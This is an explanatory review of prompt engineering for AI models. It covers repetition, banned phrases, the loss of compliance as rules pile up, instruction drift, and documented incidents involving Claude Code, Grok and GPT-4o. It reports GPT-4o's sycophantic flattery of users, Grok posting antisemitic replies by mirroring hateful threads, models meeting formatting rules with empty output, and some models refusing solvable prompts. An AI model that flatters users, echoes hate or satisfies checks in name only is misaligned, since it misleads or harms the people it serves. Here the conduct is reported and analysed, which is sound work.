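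The two studies disagree about DRY's side effects. Weidmann, who invented DRY, and his colleagues report no loss on school mathematics problems with Llama-3-70B. Chen and Wang tested smaller models and measured losses of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on mathematics. They attribute the losses to the need to reuse the same expressions in a derivation. When they replaced DRY's length-based penalty with their counting penalty, accuracy returned to normal, although one output ran to the length limit. DRY also reduced the success rate on explicit requests for repeated text from over 90% to about 10%.

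DRY would not fix the tutor's repeated hint either. It compares exact sequences of tokens, so the model could still give the same hint in other words, for example by changing "both sides" to "each side".

### Telling a model not to repeat itself

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested an instruction against repetition in small models that work as agents. An agent calls external tools, and when a call fails, the surrounding software normally adds the call and its error message to the context. In six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, adding them raised the failed call's average probability among four candidate calls from 0.06 to 0.54. About 83% of the effect came from the text of the call being in the context, regardless of whether the message reported a failure.

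Telling the models not to repeat a failed call left its probability practically unchanged. Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks with greedy decoding:

| Change | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 42% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| Failed call deleted from the context | 80% | 33% |
| Failed call replaced with a description | 16% | 33% |
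| Failed call blocked during decoding | 8% | 42% |

The drop from 31% to 24% could be due to chance. The instruction did help the model solve more tasks, though Gumaan could not identify why. Deleting the failure led to the most repetition, because it restored the exact context in which the model had made the mistake. Much larger models may well follow such an instruction better.

Rewording a request does not reliably prevent loops either. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E2B for the 88 constellations, it gave mostly correct names up to number 47 and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. It looped in 7 of 8 runs with reasoning off and a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers report that such loops persist when the prompt is changed. Supplying the names or asking for them in smaller groups might keep the model from reaching the point where it gets stuck, but the researchers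 did not test this.

An instruction probably fails against loops because each repetition strengthens the loop but not the instruction. Suppose "do not repeat yourself" lowered the log-odds of each loop token by 2. A token with log-odds of 6 would drop to 4, which is still a probability of 98%, and top-p sampling at 0.9 would still leave it as the only candidate. An instruction probably works better against a stock phrase at the start of a new conversation, because no earlier copies strengthen the phrase and the model has many other ways to begin. Restatement falls in between, because the hint or question is already in the context and the model can copy it.

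### Restated questions and hints

Some repetition is useful, so an instruction against it needs to define which kind to avoid. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts repetition as a fault only when it clearly makes an answer less efficient, less readable or worse. Giving a painting's title and artist in a heading and again in a list is a fault, but a single closing restatement is acceptable if it connects the reasoning to the answer.

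Models rarely copy a whole question. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) searched 477,240 outputs for near-verbatim copies and found 176, or 0.037%. But the search compared the question only with whole parts of the output that were about the same length, so it would have missed a long answer that opens with the question. It would also have missed most paraphrases.

Controlled tests of the instruction "do not restate the question" seem to be lacking. It should be easy to follow, since a reply can start with the answer, but it should apply only to the text the user sees. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that giving a model the prompt twice made little difference when the model reasoned step by step. The paper's explanation is that reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt anyway. If that repetition is useful, banning it could make the answers worse.

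For the tutor's repeated hints, the developer could combine a ban with an alternative:

> Do not restate the student's question. If a hint has not helped, do not rephrase it. Try another approach, such as the same step with smaller numbers.

The application can also compare each new hint with earlier ones, but the comparison is hard to get right. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes Lita, a chat companion that nine colleagues used for about a month. Before Lita started a conversation, a second model call checked the planned message. It flagged 63% of these messages for repeating a theme from the last five turns, yet two of the nine users still complained about repeated topics. The check also needs the earlier turns. If the software drops them from the context, as once happened in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the model can repeat itself because it no longer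 has a record of what it did.

### Stock phrases and banned-phrase lists

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, identify stock phrases by comparing how often a model and human writers use them:

ρ = frequency in model text / frequency in human text

In 2,000 stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" had a ratio of about 85,500, partly because it is so rare in human writing. "Shimmered" had a ratio of about 2,900. The phrases differ between model families, so a list made for one model may not help much with another. Some habits are stranger, such as OpenAI's models repeatedly mentioning goblins.

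The simplest remedy is to list the phrases in the system prompt and forbid them. Lita's prompt began with a one-line instruction not to sound like a poem, but the replies stayed too poetic, so the developers listed nine forbidden expressions. These then appeared in about 1% of Lita's messages, compared with 17.4% of the notes the same model wrote about itself without the list. The notes are a more reflective kind of text, so the list may account for only part of the difference.

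The list did not change Lita's style as a whole. Sensory words that were not on it remained about twice as common in Lita's messages as in the users', after adjusting for length. The list also banned the ellipsis, but 13% of Lita's replies to users still contained one. A developer who wants a plainer style should describe that style and show examples, and use a list only for particular phrases.

Examples in a prompt can become stock phrases. The prompt for Lita's private notes offered two openings, and 99.5% of the 184 notes began with one of them. Ikeda and Ishikawa at first mistook this uniformity for a habit of the model.

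Paech and colleagues doubt that banned-word lists in prompts work well, and they enforce their bans in software. Blocking single tokens is too crude for this. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on the first token also removes "cat". Their Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared, goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again:

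p_new = p_old · 10⁻¹⁰ˢ

The strength s runs from 0 to 1. At 0.2, the probability falls to a hundredth of its previous value. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" may start at 0.99 and fall to 0.0099, while the next candidate, "mural", has only 0.0005. The sampler discards any candidate with less than a tenth of the most likely candidate's probability, so it discards "mural" and keeps "tapestry", and the essay can stay on its subject.

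At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase without lowering the quality scores that GPT-5 gave the stories, but it cut generation speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with a list of 8,000. Paech and colleagues therefore also trained the model to avoid the phrases, using a method they call FTPO. Where a listed phrase would begin, FTPO makes its first token less likely and several alternatives more likely, such as other names in place of "Elara". This removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases from Gemma's stories, but only 66% from those of Llama 3.3 70B. The developers of Jais 3 used FTPO against loops, training the model on its own looping outputs.

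The tutor's developer probably needs only a short list of phrases in the prompt. A program can find them by counting the most common openings and three-word sequences in a few hundred replies from different conversations. It should also check for wording from the tutor's own prompt, such as the suggestions to ask "what to subtract from both sides" and "what 10% would be".

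## Many constraints and long conversations

The homework tutor's prompt began with three short rules. After changes to fix leaked answers, verbosity and repetition, it has more than a dozen, some with exceptions. Each new rule gave the model another instruction it could break and probably made it follow the older ones a little less reliably. Long conversations can weaken the model's adherence to instructions further, an effect called instruction drift.

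### The arithmetic of many rules

Suppose a model follows each rule with probability p, and breaking one rule makes it no more or less likely to break another. The probability that a reply follows all k rules is then pᵏ:

| Compliance with each rule | 5 rules | 10 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To get 90% of replies completely right with 20 rules, the model would have to follow each rule 99.5% of the time.

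In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models with 1 to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 types. One prompt called for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Code checked every rule, so the scores don't depend on an LLM judge.

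Averaged over all the models, compliance with each rule fell along a simple curve:

c(k) = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added rule reduces average compliance to 92.2% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight rules. Starting from 72.0% with one rule, it gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷, or 40.8%, for eight rules, and the measured value was 40.7%. It also predicted the results for 9 to 12 rules with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Individual models differ widely from this average. The factor was 0.977 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which implies that compliance at eight rules is 85% of the single-rule level for Claude and 10% for DeepSeek.

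All eight rules held in only 5.7% of the replies. This is still far more than the simple formula gives, since 0.407⁸ is less than 0.1%. The formula fails here because 40.7% is an average over very different models and prompts. Suppose one model follows each rule 75% of the time and another 6%, for an average of about 40%. The first follows all eight rules in 10% of its replies and the second almost never does, so their combined rate is 5%. Mixing prompts that have easy rules with prompts that have hard ones has the same effect.

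Failures also cluster within a reply. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most of the rules at once. Apart from refusals, Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. The exceptions were mostly rules that depend on the same feature. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that relies on the sentence count.

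GPT-5.5 did best, and its share of perfect replies fell below half at seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer. Some of these thresholds reflect how many tokens the models were allowed to output. When Claude Opus 4.7's output limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, it moved from tenth place to second.

### Which rules fail first

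Models followed many of the rules almost perfectly when a prompt contained nothing else. The differences appeared once other rules joined them:

| Rule | Compliance as the only rule | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
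| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

Compliance fell twice as fast for rules about structure and order as for rules about words. Vasileva attributes the difference to how much a rule requires the model to keep track of while it writes. Including the word "solar" takes one decision, but a rule against using any word twice applies to every word of the essay. Partial scores support this explanation. Under the rule against repeated words, models received 79% of the available partial credit but passed only 28% of the time, so they evidently applied the rule, but not consistently. Models may have done well on the forbidden-word rule partly because the word was unlikely to appear anyway, as with Rana's low-pressure words.

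The task can also make a model less likely to follow the rules. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combined formatting rules with tasks of varying difficulty and found that compliance fell by 2% to 21%, with the largest drops for rules about the end of the answer. The tutor may therefore be more likely to break a rule to finish with a question than a rule to begin with one.

Vasileva included 444 prompts whose rules couldn't all be followed, such as one that banned the letter "e" and required the word "telephone". In conflicts of this kind, models often included the required word but never obeyed the letter ban. Models also satisfied rules in unhelpful ways. The code blocks were empty in 82% of the replies that passed the rule requiring them.

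### Planning, checking and trying again

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan its reply first did not help. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse, falling below half at seven rules, compared with eight in a control run with the same output limit but no planning step. But in the tutoring experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a plan prevented most leaks. A plan can settle what a tutor will ask, but it probably does little to help a model count sentences as it writes.

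Having each model check and revise its own reply raised GPT-5.5's limit from seven rules to eight. It also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's share of perfect replies by 11.5 percentage points but did not change Claude Opus 4.7's share.

Generating five replies and keeping a good one helped somewhat more. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time. In the test, the largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the 51 to 54 expected from independent attempts. The replies almost always differed, but a model that failed on a prompt once tended to fail on it again. Retries also require a way to recognise a good reply, which a developer has for word counts but not for the quality of a hint.

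Repeating the rules can help when there are only a few. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, a prompt that emphasised the formatting rules and repeated them at the end brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. The reminder became unreliable with several rules, though that test used only ten prompts per condition. The reminder prompt also changed several things at once, so repetition may not explain all of the improvement.

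### Up to 160 rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules were always present. They set a word range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. These are the shares of essays that followed every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
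|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six rules, but Claude Sonnet 5 handled ten of Eliav's rules almost perfectly. Its 94% rate of following all ten corresponds to about 99.4% for each rule. The number of rules a model can handle therefore depends heavily on how hard the rules are, so five or six is not a general limit. The zeros at 80 rules also look worse than they are, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would get everything right in fewer than 2% of its essays.

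Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, used the simplest rules, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 of them at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19. In IFScale, a 2025 test that Kutomanov reviews, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500.

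Eliav also presented the same rules as markdown, plain text, prose and a table. No format was reliably best. Markdown and plain text mostly differed by a few points or less. The clearest difference was for Qwen 35B, whose compliance at 160 rules was 4.8 points higher with plain text. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, as its compliance at 80 rules was 11 points lower with prose than with plain text, and 15 points lower with a table. Some of its replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like an internal check of the rules.

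Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had a larger effect than markdown did, but the direction depended on the model. At 160 rules, compliance with each rule rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and did not reliably change for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who switches models should test the placement again.

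### Early rules or late ones?

Studies disagree about where in a prompt a model is most likely to follow a rule. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models up to 20 rules for marketing emails, reviews and similar texts. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early rules better, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed late ones better. In IFScale, models failed to follow late rules more often than early ones when given 150 to 200 rules, but the difference disappeared in longer lists. In Vasileva's test, which shuffled the rules, position hardly mattered.

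How Purpura and colleagues calculated the effect of position may explain part of the disagreement. For each position, they averaged over all prompts with at least that many rules. The score for position 1 includes easy prompts with only one or two rules, while the score for position 20 comes entirely from prompts with 20. If long lists lower compliance at every position, models will seem to follow early rules better even when position has no effect. Some models followed late rules better despite this bias, so the evidence for that pattern is stronger. The scores for the last positions also come from few prompts, about 200 for position 20. That may be why Claude and Gemini appeared to do very well on rule 19 and suddenly worse on rule 20.

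Conflicts between rules may matter more than their order. In the same study, a required reading level conflicted with required keywords in nearly all the models, since the keywords were often harder words. Qwen3 had trouble combining a marker at the start of the text with a reply in JSON. Vasileva saw almost no such conflicts, but the software that built those prompts had already removed incompatible combinations, rejecting about 98% of combinations for prompts with 12 rules. A developer who adds a line to a system prompt after every complaint has no such filter and has to look for contradictions by hand.

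### Artificial rules and real system prompts

Few products use constraints as narrow as a ban on the letter "e". Vasileva points out that real systems typically combine two to six broad constraints, and that the test left out tone, accuracy and everything else that code can't check. The test also counted every broken rule equally, although giving away the answer defeats a tutor's purpose and is therefore worse than writing 62 words instead of 60.

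*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combined the system prompts of 50 real agents with user requests to make 707 instructions, which averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The best model, QwQ-32B, followed every constraint in 27.2% of cases. OpenAI's o1-mini followed 59.8% of the individual constraints and all of them in 26.9% of cases. If it had followed each of twelve constraints independently 59.8% of the time, it would have followed all twelve only 0.2% of the time. Differences between models can't explain the gap between 0.2% and 26.9%, because the 59.8% average comes from a single model. The gap must come from differences between the instructions, some of which were much shorter or easier than others, and from failures that occurred together.

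Constraints that applied only under certain conditions were the hardest for most of the models. O1-mini followed 37.5% of them, compared with 59.8% of those stated plainly. This is a problem for the tutor, because most of its rules begin with "when" or "if".

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better. AdvancedIF, another test that Kutomanov reviews, has 1,645 human-written dialogues with up to 20 criteria each, and GPT-5 met all the criteria in about 78% of them. This figure is probably too high because an LLM judge did the scoring. In an experiment by Harada and colleagues, also in Kutomanov's review, 66% of replies followed all ten instructions according to an LLM judge, but 21% did according to a program. Neither Vasileva nor Eliav tested GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models, so the limits of the best current models may well be higher than those in the tables above.

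The tutor's developer can still give the model fewer rules to follow and fewer conditions to judge. The application already counts the student's attempts. It could also identify whether the student is asking for help, proposing an answer or stuck, then send only the rules for that case and the few that always apply. None of these studies tested such a design, and some errors would instead come from misidentifying the case and sending the wrong rules.

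### Instruction drift

A model that follows a rule in its first reply can break it in its tenth. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured this by having two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to answer only in French or to be very happy. For every round, the researchers replaced the last message with a fixed question, such as what a tourist could do in London, and a program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt.

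In one study, LLaMA2-chat-70B, a 2023 model, complied with its instructions steadily less over eight rounds, averaged across 200 conversations. GPT-3.5 also drifted. LLaMA even began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, although it could see only the messages they produced.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model paid less and less attention to its system prompt. In an attention head, every earlier token gets a weight, and all the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is

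π(t) = Σᵢ α(t, i), for all tokens i in the system prompt

where α(t, i) is the weight of token i when the model writes token t. If a head spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 200 tokens would get 20% of it in a text of 1,000 tokens and 5% in a text of 4,000. The share would also fall gradually as the model writes. The researchers found something else in LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed almost level within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

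They call this attention decay, and acknowledge that they showed only that it occurs alongside drift. They illustrate it with one attention head in a smaller model than the one whose drift they measured. That the model adopted the other chatbot's style suggests another cause, since a model tends to continue the patterns in its context. If the tutor writes one long reply, that reply becomes an example for the next.

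To test the idea, the researchers increased the system prompt's share from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The increase reduced drift, but stronger settings also lowered the model's score on general knowledge questions. Repeating the system prompt before user messages worked better late in the conversation, though it took up much of the context.

### How strong is drift in newer tests?

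Later benchmarks often don't separate drift from the effect of adding rules. Kutomanov describes a 2024 benchmark, MMMT-IF, in which three models followed 81% of their instructions at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. But the number of instructions also grew during the conversation, to as many as six. Repeating them all at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points, so the models could follow many of the instructions they had missed.

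*SEQUOR* (2026) separates the two effects better. It takes constraints from real conversations and tests them across 50 turns. According to Kutomanov's summary, accuracy with a single constraint fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last. It fell by more than 38% with several constraints at once, and by more than 40% when they arrived one after another. In the hardest setting, most models were below 60% at turn 50, even though the active constraints had all appeared within the previous 15 turns.

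*ComplexIF* (2026), in contrast, found no consistent decline with the number of turns, or with the number of turns since the user stated a constraint. The share of solved tasks rose by 0.53 points per turn, but the standard error of 0.46 leaves room for a decline of up to about 0.4 points per turn. *SEQUOR* found a decline of about 0.2 points per turn for a single constraint, so the two findings are compatible. Drift with one simple rule may be too slow to notice in a short conversation but still matter after 50 turns.

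A failure late in a conversation can have a cause other than drift. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that coding agents became less likely to follow an instruction as they wrote more functions, and that the number of functions predicted this better than time or turns did. But in some runs, the agent broke the instruction early and then followed it 55% of the time. In such runs, the agent may never have properly taken in the instruction, and the remedy is to fix the prompt or the way the software loads it. The tutor's developer can distinguish drift from this early failure by asking the same test question at turn 1 and turn 20, as Li and colleagues did.

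### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. At each turn, they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for good behaviour. Their measure, the KL divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They then fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

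Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

D is the divergence at a given turn. Drift should settle where the change is zero, which happens when D equals −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so this level is 20.4.

The researchers also reminded the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7. In simulated conversations with shops and airlines, the reminders reduced the average divergence of three models by 6% to 12%, and an LLM judge's scores rose by 16% to 27%. In one example from a separate writing task with a 130-word limit, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 170 and 160 words, then 125 after a reminder.

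The benefit of the reminders is more convincing than the theory. Dongre and colleagues treat the negative b as a sign of a force that pulls the model back. But b would also be about −1, the value they measured for Llama-3.1-70B, if D simply varied at random around a fixed average. For the 8B version with reminders, b was −2.44. The equation then implies that every deviation changes sign and grows by 44% per turn, so the divergence would never settle. The estimated level for the 70B model also rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall. The runs in the writing task had only eight turns, too few to show what happens in a long conversation.

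### When to remind a model, and of what

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had lost most of the assigned behaviour by the end. Some of that decline may be natural, because not every topic gives a student a chance to show symptoms.

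The researchers either sent reminders on a fixed schedule or waited until the ratings had moved too far from their starting value. This is how much each version slowed the decline:

| Content of the reminder | Fixed schedule | After detected drift |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences pointing back to the system prompt | 22% | 27% |
| The complete persona description | 35% | 38% |
| An instruction about the behaviour that had drifted | Not tested | 87% |

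Sending reminders only after drift was not reliably better than sending them on a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more reminders. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than pointing back to it. The specific instruction worked best by far. Another model wrote it after comparing the student's recent behaviour with the target, for example telling the student to show more distraction. This comparison used the same 18 items that the judges scored, which probably helped the result. No version stopped the decline completely.

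Each reminder applied only to the next reply and then disappeared from the context, and its effect seems to have faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, ratings fell by about 5 points in intervals without a reminder and hardly changed in intervals with one. The decline also continued to the end of the conversations, with no sign of the stable level that Dongre and colleagues describe. Leins and colleagues suggest that in conversations about a task, the other party's requests may restate the goal, while later messages in the chat about school did not restate the student's persona. They did not test this explanation.

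Reminders are essential when software shortens the conversation. Losing an instruction is a more basic problem than drift, because a model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. The system in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) sends the model only the relevant earlier turns and keeps lasting instructions in a separate store. Without that store, its score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95.

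The tutor's application can send the applicable rules again with every message, since they are short. It can also use what it already measures. If the last two replies were too long, it could add this line for the next one:

> Your last two replies were over 60 words. Ask one short question this time.

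## What happened when deployed system prompts were changed

Companies rarely explain publicly how a change to a system prompt went wrong, but Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI each did so in 2025 or 2026. The instructions were ordinary, such as a word limit and a request to match the user's tone. Their accounts show how such instructions can affect a product with many users, but each company investigated its own product and published few numbers.

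### A word limit in Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming tool in which a Claude model uses tool calls to read files, edit them and run commands, and writes comments to the user between calls. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, it added two length limits to the tool's system prompt. The model was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer "unless the task requires more detail". The limits were one of several measures Anthropic took because Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor.

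According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating user complaints, the company ran more ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on April 20, four days after adding them.

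This is good evidence that the first tests were too narrow, but weaker evidence of how much harm the limits did. Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give its size, explain whether 3% means percentage points or say how many evaluations it ran. With 20 evaluations and a 5% significance level for each, chance alone would produce at least one apparent change 64% of the time. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

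Anthropic doesn't explain how the limits lowered quality, and attributes the harm to their combination with other prompt changes. The comments between tool calls may help the model as well as the user. For example, a note on why a test failed stays in the context and can guide the next edit, but a 25-word limit might cut it. That limit also had no exception for difficult tasks. An ablation of each limit on its own could test this explanation, but Anthropic has not published one.

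The same investigation found two other faults, which had nothing to do with the wording of the prompt:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Lower coding quality |

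*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes weeks of complaints, but the length limits were in use for only the last few days of that period, so they cannot explain the earlier complaints. The repetition came from the bug. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but the software kept deleting it on every later turn, and an instruction against repetition could not have restored it.

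InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user who found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the reversal, and who got better results with a workaround. The workaround targeted five supposed faults at once, including advice not to reread files, so the improvement is only weak evidence for Anthropic's diagnosis, although InfoQ takes it as confirmation.

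Anthropic has since tightened its rules for prompt changes. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt now has to go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers continue to test the effect of removing individual lines. Instructions meant for one model should reach only that model. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic plans a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. More of its staff will use the public version of the tool, because they had partly been testing a different version.

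### The instructions added to Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed an update on the night of July 7 to code outside the language model, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update added outdated instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot.

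xAI used ablations to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces the three it identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human", to be engaging, and not to repeat information from the post. In xAI's view, the lines made Grok put engagement above its core values and reinforce the opinions already present in a thread, including hate speech.

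Only the first of these lines sounds risky. Reflecting the tone of a post is harmless when the post is friendly but means writing a hateful reply when the post is hateful, so tests with ordinary posts would probably have missed the problem. The third line includes a ban on repetition, much like the one in the homework tutor's prompt, but xAI blamed the line as a whole. The request to be engaging is more likely to have caused the problem than the ban.

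xAI had also edited its published prompt days earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if they were well substantiated. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to this edit and considers Grok's training and source material likely contributors. xAI gave no failure rates for its ablations, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the added instructions would have caused the same posts without the earlier edit.

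Outsiders could not check the wording because, as Willison noticed, the line about offending people does not appear in the history of Grok's published prompts. Its absence is consistent with xAI's explanation that the text came from old code. A developer who reviews only the prompt file can therefore miss part of what the model receives. The application should record the complete text it sends to the model, and developers should run their tests on that text.

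The New York Times tested the effect of xAI's deliberate edits by putting 41 questions to Grok with successive versions of its system prompt, according to The Decoder. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData (2025). A broad instruction about political style evidently did not push every answer the same way, although some of the movement each way may be ordinary variation between runs.

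### A temporary fix for GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effects quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

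Editing the prompt was faster than replacing the model, but OpenAI has not published how much it helped. The rollback began the next day, so users had little time to judge the edited prompt by itself.

The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI blames several training changes, including one that rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. It believes that together they weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. But when the prompt fix went out, the OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the fix. The earlier copy told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences during the conversation, which resembles a line that xAI blamed two months later.

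Both explanations could be right, since the same line can have little effect on one model and a large effect on another that already tends to agree with users. Testing both models with both prompts would show whether they are. For example, the old model might flatter users in 10% of its replies with either prompt, while the new model does so in 20% with the edited prompt and 40% with the original. The training would then account for an increase of 10 points even with the edited prompt, and the original line would add another 20, but only in the new model. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. It promised to improve both its training and its system prompts in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

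As with Claude Code, OpenAI's update had passed its tests before release. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of those tests measured sycophancy.

### Controlled comparisons

In these incidents, several things changed at once. Controlled tests can hold the model and the questions fixed and vary only the system prompt.

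Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, score whether models leave users in control. The benchmark covers six behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user, and guiding a student without stating the answer. To test the influence of the system prompt, the researchers gave nine models from 2026 the same 600 test messages, 100 for each behaviour, under four conditions. OpenAI's o3 scored the replies. These are the scores averaged over the nine models:

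| System prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| Be a helpful, accurate and respectful assistant | 45.5% |
| Support the user's autonomy | 54.2% |
| Follow the request directly, without unnecessary follow-up questions | 40.5% |

The general request to be helpful changed no model's score by more than 3.9 points and raised the score of only five of the nine. Every model scored highest with the autonomy prompt and lowest with the direct one, but the gap ranged from 6.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

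The gap also depended on the behaviour, averaging 30.1 points for leaving important decisions to the user and 2.8 for correcting misinformation. For guiding students, it averaged 10.7 and ranged from 2.9 for GPT-5.4 to 20.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A developer who adds "be direct" to a tutor's system prompt to shorten its replies could therefore also get more leaked answers, depending on the model.

Sturgeon and colleagues point out that the autonomy prompt explicitly asks for three of the six behaviours, so part of the gain comes from the models following instructions. Each condition also had only one wording, so phrasing may explain some of the differences.

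The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on asking clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the user's message, even one that had little to do with asking questions, such as a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. The researchers did not see this sensitivity in other models, and they did not retest this one in the later comparison.

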